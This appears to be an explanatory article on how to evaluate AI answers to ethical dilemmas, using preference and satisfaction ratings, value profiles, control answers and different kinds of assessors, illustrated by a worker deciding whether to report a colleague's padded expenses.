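# Judging AI decisions on ethical dilemmas by human preference and satisfaction ratings

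## What is judged when people rate an AI's answer to an ethical dilemma

An ethical dilemma is a choice in which each option serves one value but compromises another, and reasonable people disagree about which to choose. People now take such choices to AI systems, mostly chatbots built on large language models. Developers and researchers can check an AI's arithmetic or code, but they usually can't check its answer to a dilemma in the same way. Instead, they ask assessors which of two answers is better, how pleasing an answer is, or whether it suits the person who asked. An assessor may be the person with the dilemma, an outsider, an expert or another language model.

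### Why there is no answer key

Philosophers use the word "dilemma" more strictly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces one when she is required to do each of two acts, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon fails the last condition. The owner wants it back but is out of his mind, so the borrower should keep it for now, because protecting people from harm outweighs returning property on time. Sartre's student is harder to advise. He wants to fight the Germans, who killed his brother in 1940, but his mother lives with him and he is her only consolation. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas, and their successors can always reply that one obligation may override the other even when we don't know which.

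Someone evaluating an AI doesn't need to settle that dispute, only to recognize that sensible people disagree. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) borrows the ethicist Rushworth Kidder's distinction between moral temptations, which set right against wrong, and ethical dilemmas, which set right against right. For temptations, researchers can collect a crowd's judgment once and score every model against it. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) includes both kinds of case in one test. In one scenario, where an answer key makes sense, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate into them. In another, where no answer key exists, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist.

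A majority vote would still produce an answer key, though a weak one. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators each chose an action for the same 100 dilemmas, and any two of them agreed only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. A vote among three people gives every dilemma a label, but three other people might well have produced different labels.

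*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning in answers to 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria in total for what good reasoning about each scenario should contain, whichever conclusion it reaches. As a check, separate groups of experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). So it seems possible to grade the reasoning without dictating the verdict. The grades still depend on how the criteria are written, and a reanalysis, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), traced part of the models' poor performance to the criteria's wording and coverage. The larger limitation here is that the criteria are the same for everybody, so they can't show whether an answer suits the person who asked.

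### A colleague's padded expenses

Suppose Ruth discovers that Martin, her coworker of six years, is padding his expenses. He claims for taxis he never took and enters family meals as client dinners. Company rules require staff to report this. Ruth values loyalty to people close to her much more than following rules, and she asks an AI what to do.

In the control answer, the AI advises Ruth to report Martin, without adapting to her values. The same AI gives the treatment answer after receiving her value profile, which records how much weight she gives to different values. Evaluators draw up the profile from a questionnaire or from her past choices. With the profile, the AI advises her to speak to Martin first and give him the chance to put things right.

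*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) measured how far 83 people put fairness above loyalty, then asked how likely they were to report seven offences, among them embezzling $1,000 from work. People who leaned towards fairness were more willing to report, with a correlation of .28. Willingness also fell when the offender was someone close, from 5.3 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 4.3 for a close family member. These were imagined cases, but Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes survey data from more than 42,000 US government employees in which moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal. Ruth's values are therefore worth knowing, but they don't settle what she would do, since a correlation of .28 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between people.

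"Report him" is also a plausible recommendation from an unadapted AI. Yuan and colleagues found that the 2024 models with reasonably stable answers chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on assaults, frauds and burglaries committed by strangers, acquaintances, friends and relatives. On average, the models answered yes to "Do you report it?" in more than nine cases out of ten, but to "Do people report it?" in only about half. Norms about reporting crime are fairly clear, though, and an AI might well be less firm about something as small as a few taxi fares.

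### Four questions about the same two answers

Once an assessor has both answers in front of her, an evaluator can ask several things, and evaluations often run them together:

- Which answer do you prefer? (a preference rating)
- How satisfied are you with this answer? (a satisfaction score)
- Which answer fits this person's values? (an alignment rating)
- Which answer is right?

If Ruth is the assessor, she can give four different verdicts on the same two answers without contradicting herself. She finds fit easy to judge, because speaking to Martin first is just like her. But she prefers the other answer, because she had already thought of talking to him and wanted to hear the case for reporting. She rates her satisfaction with both at 3 out of 7, since neither gave her any idea how to begin the conversation. When asked which is right, she says she thinks a decent person could do either.

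The gap between preference and fit appears in real data. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between AI advisors. The most popular advisor, with 40% of the choices, argued from a person's own values but recommended the opposite decision. Preference can also differ from other judgements. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the AI's answer less human-looking in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. That study was not about values, and putting both questions on one screen may have influenced the replies. Still, its results suggest that one judgement can't be safely inferred from another, even when the same person is looking at the same pair.

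A choice between two bad answers still produces a winner, whereas satisfaction scores can be low for both. Satisfaction and preference ratings also measure different things. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) follows an international standard that defines satisfaction by the positive attitudes, emotions or comfort that result from using a system. Ruth might be greatly comforted to read that she need not report Martin today, yet suspect that the advice is poor.

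Fit and rightness are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse, because people tend to think their own values are the right ones. The difference is clearer when someone else judges the answer. A colleague of Ruth's who believes in rules can read her profile, agree that speaking to Martin first suits her, and still think she ought to report him. Kellogg Insight (2024), a business school's magazine, describes research in which people made a similar distinction. They saw employees who kept quiet about a co-worker's wrongdoing as much more loyal but less moral.

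Much of the research on AI and human values doesn't distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that 79% never defined or described values, while 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, define values as guiding principles that hold across situations and vary in importance, and preferences as rankings of the options at hand. In their example, an assistant program refuses a student's request for a thesis extension because its owner has always refused such requests. The refusal matches the owner's past choices but not what she cares about, since this student has had a family emergency and the owner would have granted the extension.

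### Where the method comes from

The habit of asking people to pick between two answers is familiar from the way developers train language models. A model receives a prompt and produces two responses, and a rater picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such picks and use them to fit a reward model, a second program that assigns each response a number. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers. (A newer technique, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and learns from the pairs directly.) Getting from picks to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, on which the chance of choosing an option rises exponentially with its utility U, meaning how much it is worth to the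 chooser. For two answers A and B this gives:

P(A over B) = e^(βU(A)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B)))

The parameter β measures how closely the rater's choices follow utility. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and when it is large, she picks the answer with higher utility almost every time. If β is 1 and A is worth one unit more than B, she picks A about 73% of the time. The single number U combines everything that influenced Ruth, whether loyalty, relief or a neat layout, and nobody can separate these influences from one pick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object on wider grounds to treating preferences as a measure of values. Pairwise comparison has nonetheless spread from training to testing, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) describes human preference evaluations as widely used for comparing models.

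The terms "control" and "treatment" come from experimental science. In a second study, Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned 142 people to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favor of fairness were then more willing to report offenders, scoring 4.98 versus 4.47 on the seven-point scale. Because the assignment was random, the essays are the most likely cause of the difference. When evaluators test an adapted AI, they apply the treatment to the answer, and one assessor can read both versions. The model and the dilemma stay the same, and only the adaptation changes.

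In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 51 people read ordinary and value-adapted responses and rated how strongly each expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings of the targeted values rose by 0.19 points, a small effect, while ratings of other values hardly changed, as intended. These ratings show whether readers could see the values in the text, not whether they liked the adapted responses better. A test of preference would also need the two responses to differ only in the values they express. If the adapted response is also longer and kinder, readers might prefer it for its length or kindness.

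### Reliability and validity

Any of these ratings can be unreliable, meaning inconsistent, or invalid, meaning that they don't measure what the evaluator claims they measure. If Ruth prefers one answer on Tuesday and the other on Friday, after reading the same texts, her judgement has poor repeatability. If ten outsiders read her profile and split evenly over which answer fits her, their inter-rater agreement is poor. Ma and colleagues point out that "Measures can be reliable but still not be valid." For example, if every assessor always preferred the treatment answer because it was more politely worded, their ratings would be perfectly reliable but would contain no information about Ruth's values.

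Changing the question can make ratings more reliable but less valid. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, annotators often disagreed about which action was preferable, but the same annotators agreed almost perfectly about what would benefit the person in the story. Their kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is complete, was about 0.32 for the action and 0.92 for the benefit. A researcher could get more consistent data by asking about benefit instead, but the data would no longer measure which action people find preferable.

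Disagreement does not always mean error. Ruth and her rule-minded colleague should prefer different answers because they have different values, and a method that made them agree would hide that difference. But when both judge which answer fits Ruth, they are judging the same fact, so if they disagree, either one of them has misread her or her profile has too little information to settle the question.

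Hegemann and colleagues checked both properties for a 13-item questionnaire on whether an AI seems to understand a user's values and act on them. For reliability, they tested whether the items in each half rise and fall together. The halves scored .89 and .91 on Cronbach's alpha, where .70 is the usual minimum. They ran no repeat test because, they argued, perceived alignment shifts with each interaction. For validity, they compared cases where the answer should be obvious, such as a travel assistant that plans a trip to London, England, and one that books the user into London, Ontario. Scores for acting on the user's values differed sharply in the expected direction. These scores also correlated with trust in the system at about .64, a plausible link that is still weak enough to suggest the questionnaire measures more than trust. It still measures only perceived alignment, so Ruth could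 feel thoroughly understood by an AI that misunderstands her.

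## Measuring a person's values and building the answers to compare

To find out whether an AI has understood Ruth, and not only whether she feels understood, an evaluator needs a profile of her values made before she sees any answer. The profile can come from a questionnaire, test scenarios or a statistical model of her past choices, and these may give different results. The evaluator then uses the profile to produce a treatment answer and picks a control answer to compare it with. The choice of control matters as much as the profile because it determines what a preference for the treatment answer means.

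### Ten values and 21 short portraits

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz groups human values into ten kinds by the goal behind them: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence and conformity matter most for Ruth. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) defines benevolence as care for the welfare of people one meets often, and lists "loyal" under it. Conformity means holding back from acts that would upset others or break social norms, and it includes "obedient".

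The Portrait Values Questionnaire covers all ten values in 21 items. Each item describes a person, and Ruth rates how much that person is like her. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives two examples from this family of questionnaires: "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. The assumption is that people can recognize their own values in someone else even if they have never put those values into words.

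The answer scale published by GESIS, a German social science institute, runs from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). An analyst can reverse the numbers so that high scores mean strong values, then average the items for each value and subtract the respondent's average over all 21 items. In an invented example, Ruth's reversed ratings average 5.5 on benevolence, 2.5 on conformity and 4 overall, so her scores are +1.5 and −1.5. The subtraction removes differences in how much people agree with the items overall and leaves each person's order of priorities, which a dilemma tests.

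Most people finish the 21 items in two to five minutes, but the scores are imprecise. Schwartz reports an average reliability of .57 on Cronbach's alpha, with some values as low as .41, against the usual minimum of .70. This does little harm in a survey of thousands, where errors average out, but it matters a good deal when the score decides what an AI tells one person. A newer 57-item version averages .77 for the same ten values and takes four to eight minutes, so it seems the better choice for this purpose.

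Schwartz puts "honest" under benevolence, next to "loyal", so we can't tell from a high benevolence score whether Ruth would protect Martin or tell the truth about him. The items also deliberately leave out context, although Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular setting may vary around their general ones. Mentioning the workplace in the instructions would probably help measure Ruth's priorities there.

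### Scenario probes

Scenario probes infer a person's values from their decisions instead of their self-description. The evaluator picks a decision attribute, a tendency in how someone chooses, and writes scenarios that force a choice that reveals it. In medical triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first, these include merit focus (favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame), affiliation focus (favouring one's own side), personal safety (how much danger to accept to treat someone) and search or stay (whether to leave a patient and look for others). *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) includes a scenario that would probe merit focus. A car has hit a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. A medic who treats the other patient first has put merit ahead of medical need.

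Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, used probes to measure attributes such as how strongly people favour saving the most lives. In one probe, participants see two casualties and choose among five courses of action. Each choice yields a score on the attribute. The researchers combine the scores using kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth curve over each score and adds the curves together. The resulting distribution shows whether someone's choices consistently lean one way or vary between extremes, which an average would hide.

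The main drawback is the number of questions required. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. Smoothing can't supply the information the missing probes would have given. Cohn and colleagues later compensated by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger group who had completed both simple trade-offs and realistic scenarios.

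A profile built from probes also reflects only the setting of those probes. Cohn and colleagues describe decision attributes as stable traits that apply across domains, but their evidence comes from triage, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that Ruth's affiliation focus in battlefield scenarios carries over to expense claims.

### A model fitted to choices

The evaluator can also infer Ruth's values from pairs of options she has chosen between. A typical item might be this: a close colleague left an hour early and wants Ruth to sign his time sheet as though he had stayed, and she can sign or refuse. The evaluator codes each option for the values it serves. Signing gets 1 for loyalty and 0 for rules, and refusing gets the reverse. A logistic model then gives the chance that she picks option A over option B:

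P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two options' codes on the first value, and w₁ is the weight Ruth gives that value. This is the choice formula from the previous section, with utility written out as a weighted sum of values. If her weights are 1.8 for loyalty and 0.7 for rules (again, invented numbers), z is 1.1 and the probability that she signs is 75%. In practice nobody knows the weights in advance, so a computer searches for the set that makes her actual choices most probable, and those weights become her profile.

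If every item sets loyalty against rules with the same stakes, the model can estimate only the difference between the two weights, so weights of 5.1 and 4.0 fit exactly as well as 1.8 and 0.7. To estimate each weight separately, the evaluator needs items with varied stakes, including some in which a large favour conflicts with a trivial rule. If Ruth always chooses loyalty, the best-fitting weight grows without limit, and analysts have to restrain it, usually by penalising large weights. A large weight could mean that Ruth cares deeply about loyalty or only that she answers consistently.

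The profile can't include a value that the evaluator didn't code. If Ruth signed because she is afraid of the colleague, for example, the model will attribute her signing to loyalty.

### How well profiles predict

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes people's values without hand-coding. A language model read some of one person's past ratings and wrote a short description of the values that would explain them. Another model predicted the same person's ratings of other items from that description alone. The researchers measured how much the description reduced the prediction error, compared with knowing nothing about the person. On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings, which doesn't mean that 70%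 of the predictions were right. The raw ratings generally predicted better, but the person described can read a description and object to it.

Demographic facts are a poor substitute for measuring a person's values. They added little in Sorensen and colleagues' tests, except on the political survey, where party affiliation helped a lot. Models may also use stereotypes to infer values from these facts. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer as a man and as a woman, and the male persona scored 0.51 higher on conformity. In European survey data on 37,498 people, the difference between the sexes was 0.02.

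*Value Portrait* is mainly a benchmark for the values of language models, but its construction also tests how well questionnaire scores predict people's reactions to advice. Han and colleagues collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and generated five answers to each. About 46 people rated each answer by how similar it was to their own thoughts, and also completed the 21-item questionnaire. The researchers kept an answer as a marker of a value if its ratings had a statistically significant correlation stronger than 0.3 with people's scores for that value.

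Of the 5,200 answer-value pairings, 549 passed. With that many pairings and so few raters for each, chance alone would produce roughly 200 correlations that pass, so many of the 549 are probably false. Even a real correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings. Questionnaire scores are therefore a weak guide to whether Ruth will recognize a particular piece of advice as her own.

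Predicting a crowd is easier. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether the poster behaved acceptably, together with 51,776 judgements and the reasons people gave. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Sort the values in people's reasons into 60 kinds and count how often each occurs.
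2. For each topic, draw a set of value frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of proportions that add up to 1. A setting (α = 10) lets topics depart moderately from the overall counts.
3. For each human judgement of a dilemma, sample one profile from its topic, such as three leading values with their weights.
4. Put each profile in a model's prompt, collect the verdicts, and compare the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

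The average gap between the two shares was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best alternative. Where people disagreed most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. But coin tosses would also match an evenly divided group almost perfectly, so part of that improvement may come from more varied verdicts. The researchers also tested the method on the same dataset that supplied their overall value counts. And because each profile belongs to a topic rather than a person, the method could reproduce an even split while misjudging every individual in it.

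### From profile to treatment answer

The simplest way to build a treatment answer is to put the profile in the prompt, as scores or as a written description. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Their Medical Triage Alignment dataset has 62 scenarios, which cognitive scientists wrote to test six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert (close to merit focus) and utilitarianism. Each option carries a label such as high or low fairness. The prompt defines an attribute and describes how someone high or low in it behaves.

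Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers also sampled five answers using the prompt for the target level and five using the prompt for the opposite level. They counted each target-level answer as a vote for the option it chose and each opposite-level answer as a vote against the option it chose. With this voting, the best model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, chose the correct option 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, both up from about 50%, while Falcon 7B hardly improved.

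Ravichandran and colleagues used only the prompt and got about 75% from three of four newer models. In their thief scenario, the control answer was to treat the thief first because of the injuries. With a prompt for high moral desert, the answer was to treat the other patient first because of that person's greater "moral merit".

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, take the final choice away from the language model, in a method they call few-shot comparative regression. The model scores every candidate answer on every attribute, with all the candidates in view and five similar, already scored cases as a guide. A formula then picks the candidate with the smallest distance d from the profile:

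d = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Here s₁ is the answer's score on the first attribute and t₁ is the profile's target. Suppose Ruth's targets are 0.9 for loyalty and 0.2 for authority. An answer that recommends reporting Martin scores 0.2 and 0.9, so its distance is 0.99. An answer that recommends talking to him scores 0.8 and 0.4, so its distance is 0.22 and it is the better match.

This method is attractive because unadapted models lean towards answers that score high on every moral attribute, and prompting only partly corrects this. Its gains over prompting are modest, though. On everyday moral questions, Adams and colleagues reached about 58% accuracy with a small model and 59% with one more than twenty times larger, while prompting reached 55% with both. Guessing would give about 50%.

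Retraining is another option. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give low ratings to survey statements about one value at a time, then tested them on everyday conflicts from Reddit. For most values with enough test cases, the models' verdicts shifted in the expected direction. None of the three models showed that shift for conformity, even though their survey ratings had changed. This is a problem for Ruth, because her low regard for rules is part of what the treatment has to convey.

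### Computing an alignment score

An alignment score compares the AI's decisions with a person's decisions or profile, without asking anyone to rate the answers. The simplest version is the percentage of dilemmas on which the AI picks the option that the person picked or that the profile favours.

Hu and colleagues average within each attribute first, so their three protocol-focus scenarios together count as much as their 21 utilitarian ones. Their unadapted models also average 50% across high and low targets almost automatically, because a fixed answer to a two-way question is right for one target and wrong for the other. A target such as "high fairness" doesn't come from a particular person. The percentage measures how well a prompt can steer the model, which is necessary for matching Ruth but isn't the same thing.

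Cohn and colleagues compare whole distributions instead. They found that with a single number as the target, scores bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 even when the AI's decisions were ideal by design. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the person's distribution P and the AI's distribution Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a medic favours merit in 80% of probes. An AI that favours it in 70% has a divergence of 0.01 from her, and one that favours it in 30% has a divergence of 0.19. Subtracting each divergence from 1 gives alignment scores of 0.99 and 0.81.

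This calculation ignores which cases produced which choices. If a medic and an AI each favour merit half the time, but always in opposite cases, they get a perfect score even though they never agree. Evaluators who use it should also report the percentage of matching decisions.

### Checking that the adaptation worked

Before assessors see the answers, the evaluator should check that the treatment answer fits the profile. Decision alignment is the easier part to check. Someone who hasn't seen Ruth's profile notes which option each answer recommends, and the evaluator compares this with the option her profile favours. Giving the AI the opposite profile should usually reverse the recommendation, and if it never does, the profile is probably having no effect. The evaluator should also count how often the treatment and control answers recommend the same option, because then assessors can compare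 only the reasons and the style.

For reason alignment, the same reader can list the values that each answer appeals to. The evaluator can't assume that an answer expresses the values its prompt asked for. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers to express particular values, only 11.25% of the answers aligned with the intended value. When they prompted it to favour benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score rose by 1.08. A prompt that asks for loyalty to Martin might therefore produce advice to play safe.

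The benchmark's standard appears strict, since it depends on whether people who hold a value find an answer close to their own thoughts. An answer can openly invoke loyalty and still not appeal to people who value it. That matters for a preference rating, though it may not for an alignment rating.

### Choosing the control

The obvious control is the default model, which receives the same dilemma and no profile. This comparison helps answer the practical question of whether people like Ruth would prefer adapted answers to the ones they get now. But the adapted answer could also win votes because it is longer or kinder, or because it refers to things Ruth said about herself.

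A deliberately misaligned control comes from the same AI with Ruth's profile reversed. Both answers then go through the same procedure and usually recommend different things. If assessors can't tell these two apart, they are unlikely to notice anything subtler, so this control is useful for checking whether the method can detect any difference. It doesn't reliably show how much adaptation helps, because someone with the reverse of Ruth's values cares little for the people around her, and advice based on those values might put off almost anyone. The misaligned answer may also be badly made, since Adams and colleagues found that prompted models struggled with low targets. If the treatment wins 85 choices out of 100 against such an answer, the default might have won 85 against it as well.

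A sham profile deals with most of this. The evaluator gives the same AI a stranger's profile in the same format, so that the answer is personalised, but not to Ruth. Nie and colleagues took a similar precaution in their training experiment. They gave a control model the same training on the same survey prompts but left its ratings unchanged, so that any difference would come from the new ratings and not from the training itself.

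In an invented example, treatment answers beat default answers in 70 of 100 choices, and sham-profile answers beat them in 62. If personalising had no effect, each would win about 50. So of the treatment's 20 points above an even split, 12 come from personalising at all, perhaps through tone, length or a feeling of attention, and about 8 come from matching Ruth in particular. An evaluator who compared only treatment and default answers would credit all 20 to Ruth's values. The subtraction assumes that the two effects add up, and with only 100 choices in each comparison, a difference of 8 could easily be chance.

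The choice of stranger matters because on some questions people fall into only a few types. Sorensen and colleagues found that sorting people into two groups kept 60% of the usable information about them on a toxicity dataset and 51% on political opinions. A stranger from Ruth's own group would produce nearly the right answer for her, so matching would look less useful than it is. But picking the least similar stranger would bring back the problems of the misaligned control.

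The best solution is probably to swap profiles among the participants, so that each person's profile serves once as a treatment and once as somebody else's sham. Both sets of answers then draw on the same profiles, and only the pairing differs. The evaluator should still record how often the real and sham profiles lead to the same recommendation. If they do so in half the dilemmas, and matching makes no difference there, the overall difference of 8 points corresponds to a difference of 16 points in the dilemmas where the recommendations differ.

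## Choosing who does the assessing

Once the two answers are ready, the evaluator has to decide who will judge them. The assessor could be Ruth herself, an outsider who has read her profile, an ethicist, or another language model. These assessors know different things, so an assessor who can answer one of the four questions may have no basis for answering another.

| Assessor | What they have to go on | What they can judge |
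|---|---|---|
| The person herself | Her own reactions and values | Preference and satisfaction, and fit with some caution |
| Outsider with her profile | Whatever the profile records | Fit with the profile |
| Ethicist or domain expert | Knowledge of moral argument or of the field | Whether the facts and reasoning are sound, but not which option is right |
| Language model | Its training and the contents of the prompt | Whether an answer meets written criteria, and anything else only after a check against people |

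### Ruth as her own assessor

Ruth has the final say on which answer she prefers and how satisfied she is with it. An outsider can only predict her reply. She is also the best-informed judge of whether an answer fits her, because she knows things about herself that a 21-item questionnaire leaves out, and she can object that an answer matches her profile but isn't like her. But whether she likes an answer can affect her judgment of fit. If she calls the treatment answer a good fit, that may be partly because she is relieved that she needn't report Martin. She has no special standing to judge which answer is right, since people with other values could reasonably choose differently.

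Most evaluations use imagined dilemmas, so even Ruth's preference is partly a forecast of what she would want if the dilemma were real. People with real dilemmas would give better evidence, but each brings a different one, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Ruth also has limited time, so a developer comparing fifty versions of an AI can't ask her to read every version's response. That is probably the main reason developers turn to other assessors.

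### What relatives know about a patient's wishes

Medical researchers have studied a task similar to the outsider's for decades. When a patient can't make decisions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. To test surrogates, researchers describe a hypothetical illness, ask the patient which treatments they would want, and separately ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answers.

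In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 systematic review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios were about life-sustaining treatment, such as restarting the heart of someone unlikely to come out of a coma. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the same review found 79% accuracy for scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% for scenarios about dementia, where guessing at a yes-or-no question would give 50%.

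Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that these discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". The discussions may therefore make surrogates more willing to guess without making their guesses more accurate.

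There is some evidence on the other side. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists accuracy figures from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It includes a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Such a discussion is more like a value profile than an ordinary family conversation is. A structured account of someone's values may therefore help where years of acquaintance don't, but one small study is weak evidence for this.

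Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a rule that uses no knowledge of the individual. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could test both, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The scenarios were fairly easy, and the researchers had to extend the rule to cases with vague odds. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects surrogates to predict more accurately because they know the patient.

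Agreement can also be high because nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted patients' choices about stroke treatment and were right 76.5% of the time overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been more accurate. After correcting for chance, agreement was slight, with a kappa of 0.18 in that scenario and −0.02 in one about joining a clinical trial.

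The same thing could easily happen with Ruth's dilemma. Suppose 80% of the participants would rather speak to Martin first. Outsiders who ignore the profiles and always choose that answer as the better fit will be right 80% of the time. The evaluator can test whether outsiders are using the profiles by giving some of them no profile, or another participant's, and measuring how far their accuracy falls.

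Surrogates make some of their errors because they consider what would be best for the patient. This may be kind, but researchers asked them to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of an algorithm that predicts a patient's wishes, though a common view was that surrogates should keep control of the decision. The other five wouldn't use one because they went by the patient's best interests. An outsider makes the same mistake by rating the advice that would be best for Ruth instead of the advice that fits her.

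Instructions seem to help people predict what someone else would choose. The life-story study also cites a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would, and when they had to choose an option. Another likely error is projection, where people fill gaps in what they know with what they would want themselves. An evaluator can check for this by asking outsiders, after they have rated the answers, what they would do in Ruth's place, and then seeing whether their mistakes lean towards their own choices.

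The comparison with relatives is imperfect, because relatives have to work out what the patient values and then apply it, while an outsider with a profile only has to compare an answer with a written record. The outsiders' alignment ratings measure how well an answer fits the profile, and only Ruth can say whether the profile is accurate. If her questionnaire exaggerated her loyalty, the outsiders could all agree that the treatment answer fits and all be wrong about her.

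### What experts can judge

Experts in a field don't necessarily know what the people they serve want. Shalowitz and colleagues report that physicians predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates did. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which the care orders in medical records agreed with patients' stated end-of-life preferences only 30.2% of the time, though poor record-keeping may explain some of the disagreement. An employment lawyer is therefore no better than anyone else at judging whether an answer suits Ruth. But she can notice that it overlooks the risk to Ruth's own job if the company learns that Ruth kept quiet.

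*MoReBench* turns this kind of knowledge into a score by means of a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one at a time. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had doctorates, and the rest had other degrees and relevant professional experience. For each scenario, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria, each covering a single point, and a second expert reviewed them. The criteria fall into five groups:

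- identifying the relevant considerations
- setting out the reasoning clearly
- weighing the considerations against each other
- helping the person act
- avoiding harmful or illegal advice

Each criterion also has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A rubric for Ruth might give +3 for weighing her friendship with Martin against her duty to the company, +2 for noting that he may have an explanation, and −3 for suggesting that she help him hide the claims. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and each one it meets raises or lowers the score in proportion to its weight. An answer gets 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

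Rubrics can credit things that a preference rating can't. Suppose the control answer warns Ruth that she could face discipline herself if she delays. If she finds this unwelcome and picks the other answer, her choice gives no sign that the warning was useful, but the answer still gets points for it under the rubric. A rubric can also show what an answer left out, which can't be learned from her choice alone.

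Narrow questions also produce better agreement. Two experts who independently checked answers against the criteria had a kappa of 0.75, more than twice that of the annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* who chose the preferable action.

Models' *MoReBench* scores had no clear relation to their positions in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on user preference. This is weak evidence that users don't reward good moral reasoning, because the comparison used scores for the models' intermediate reasoning, not their final answers, and Arena covers every kind of question.

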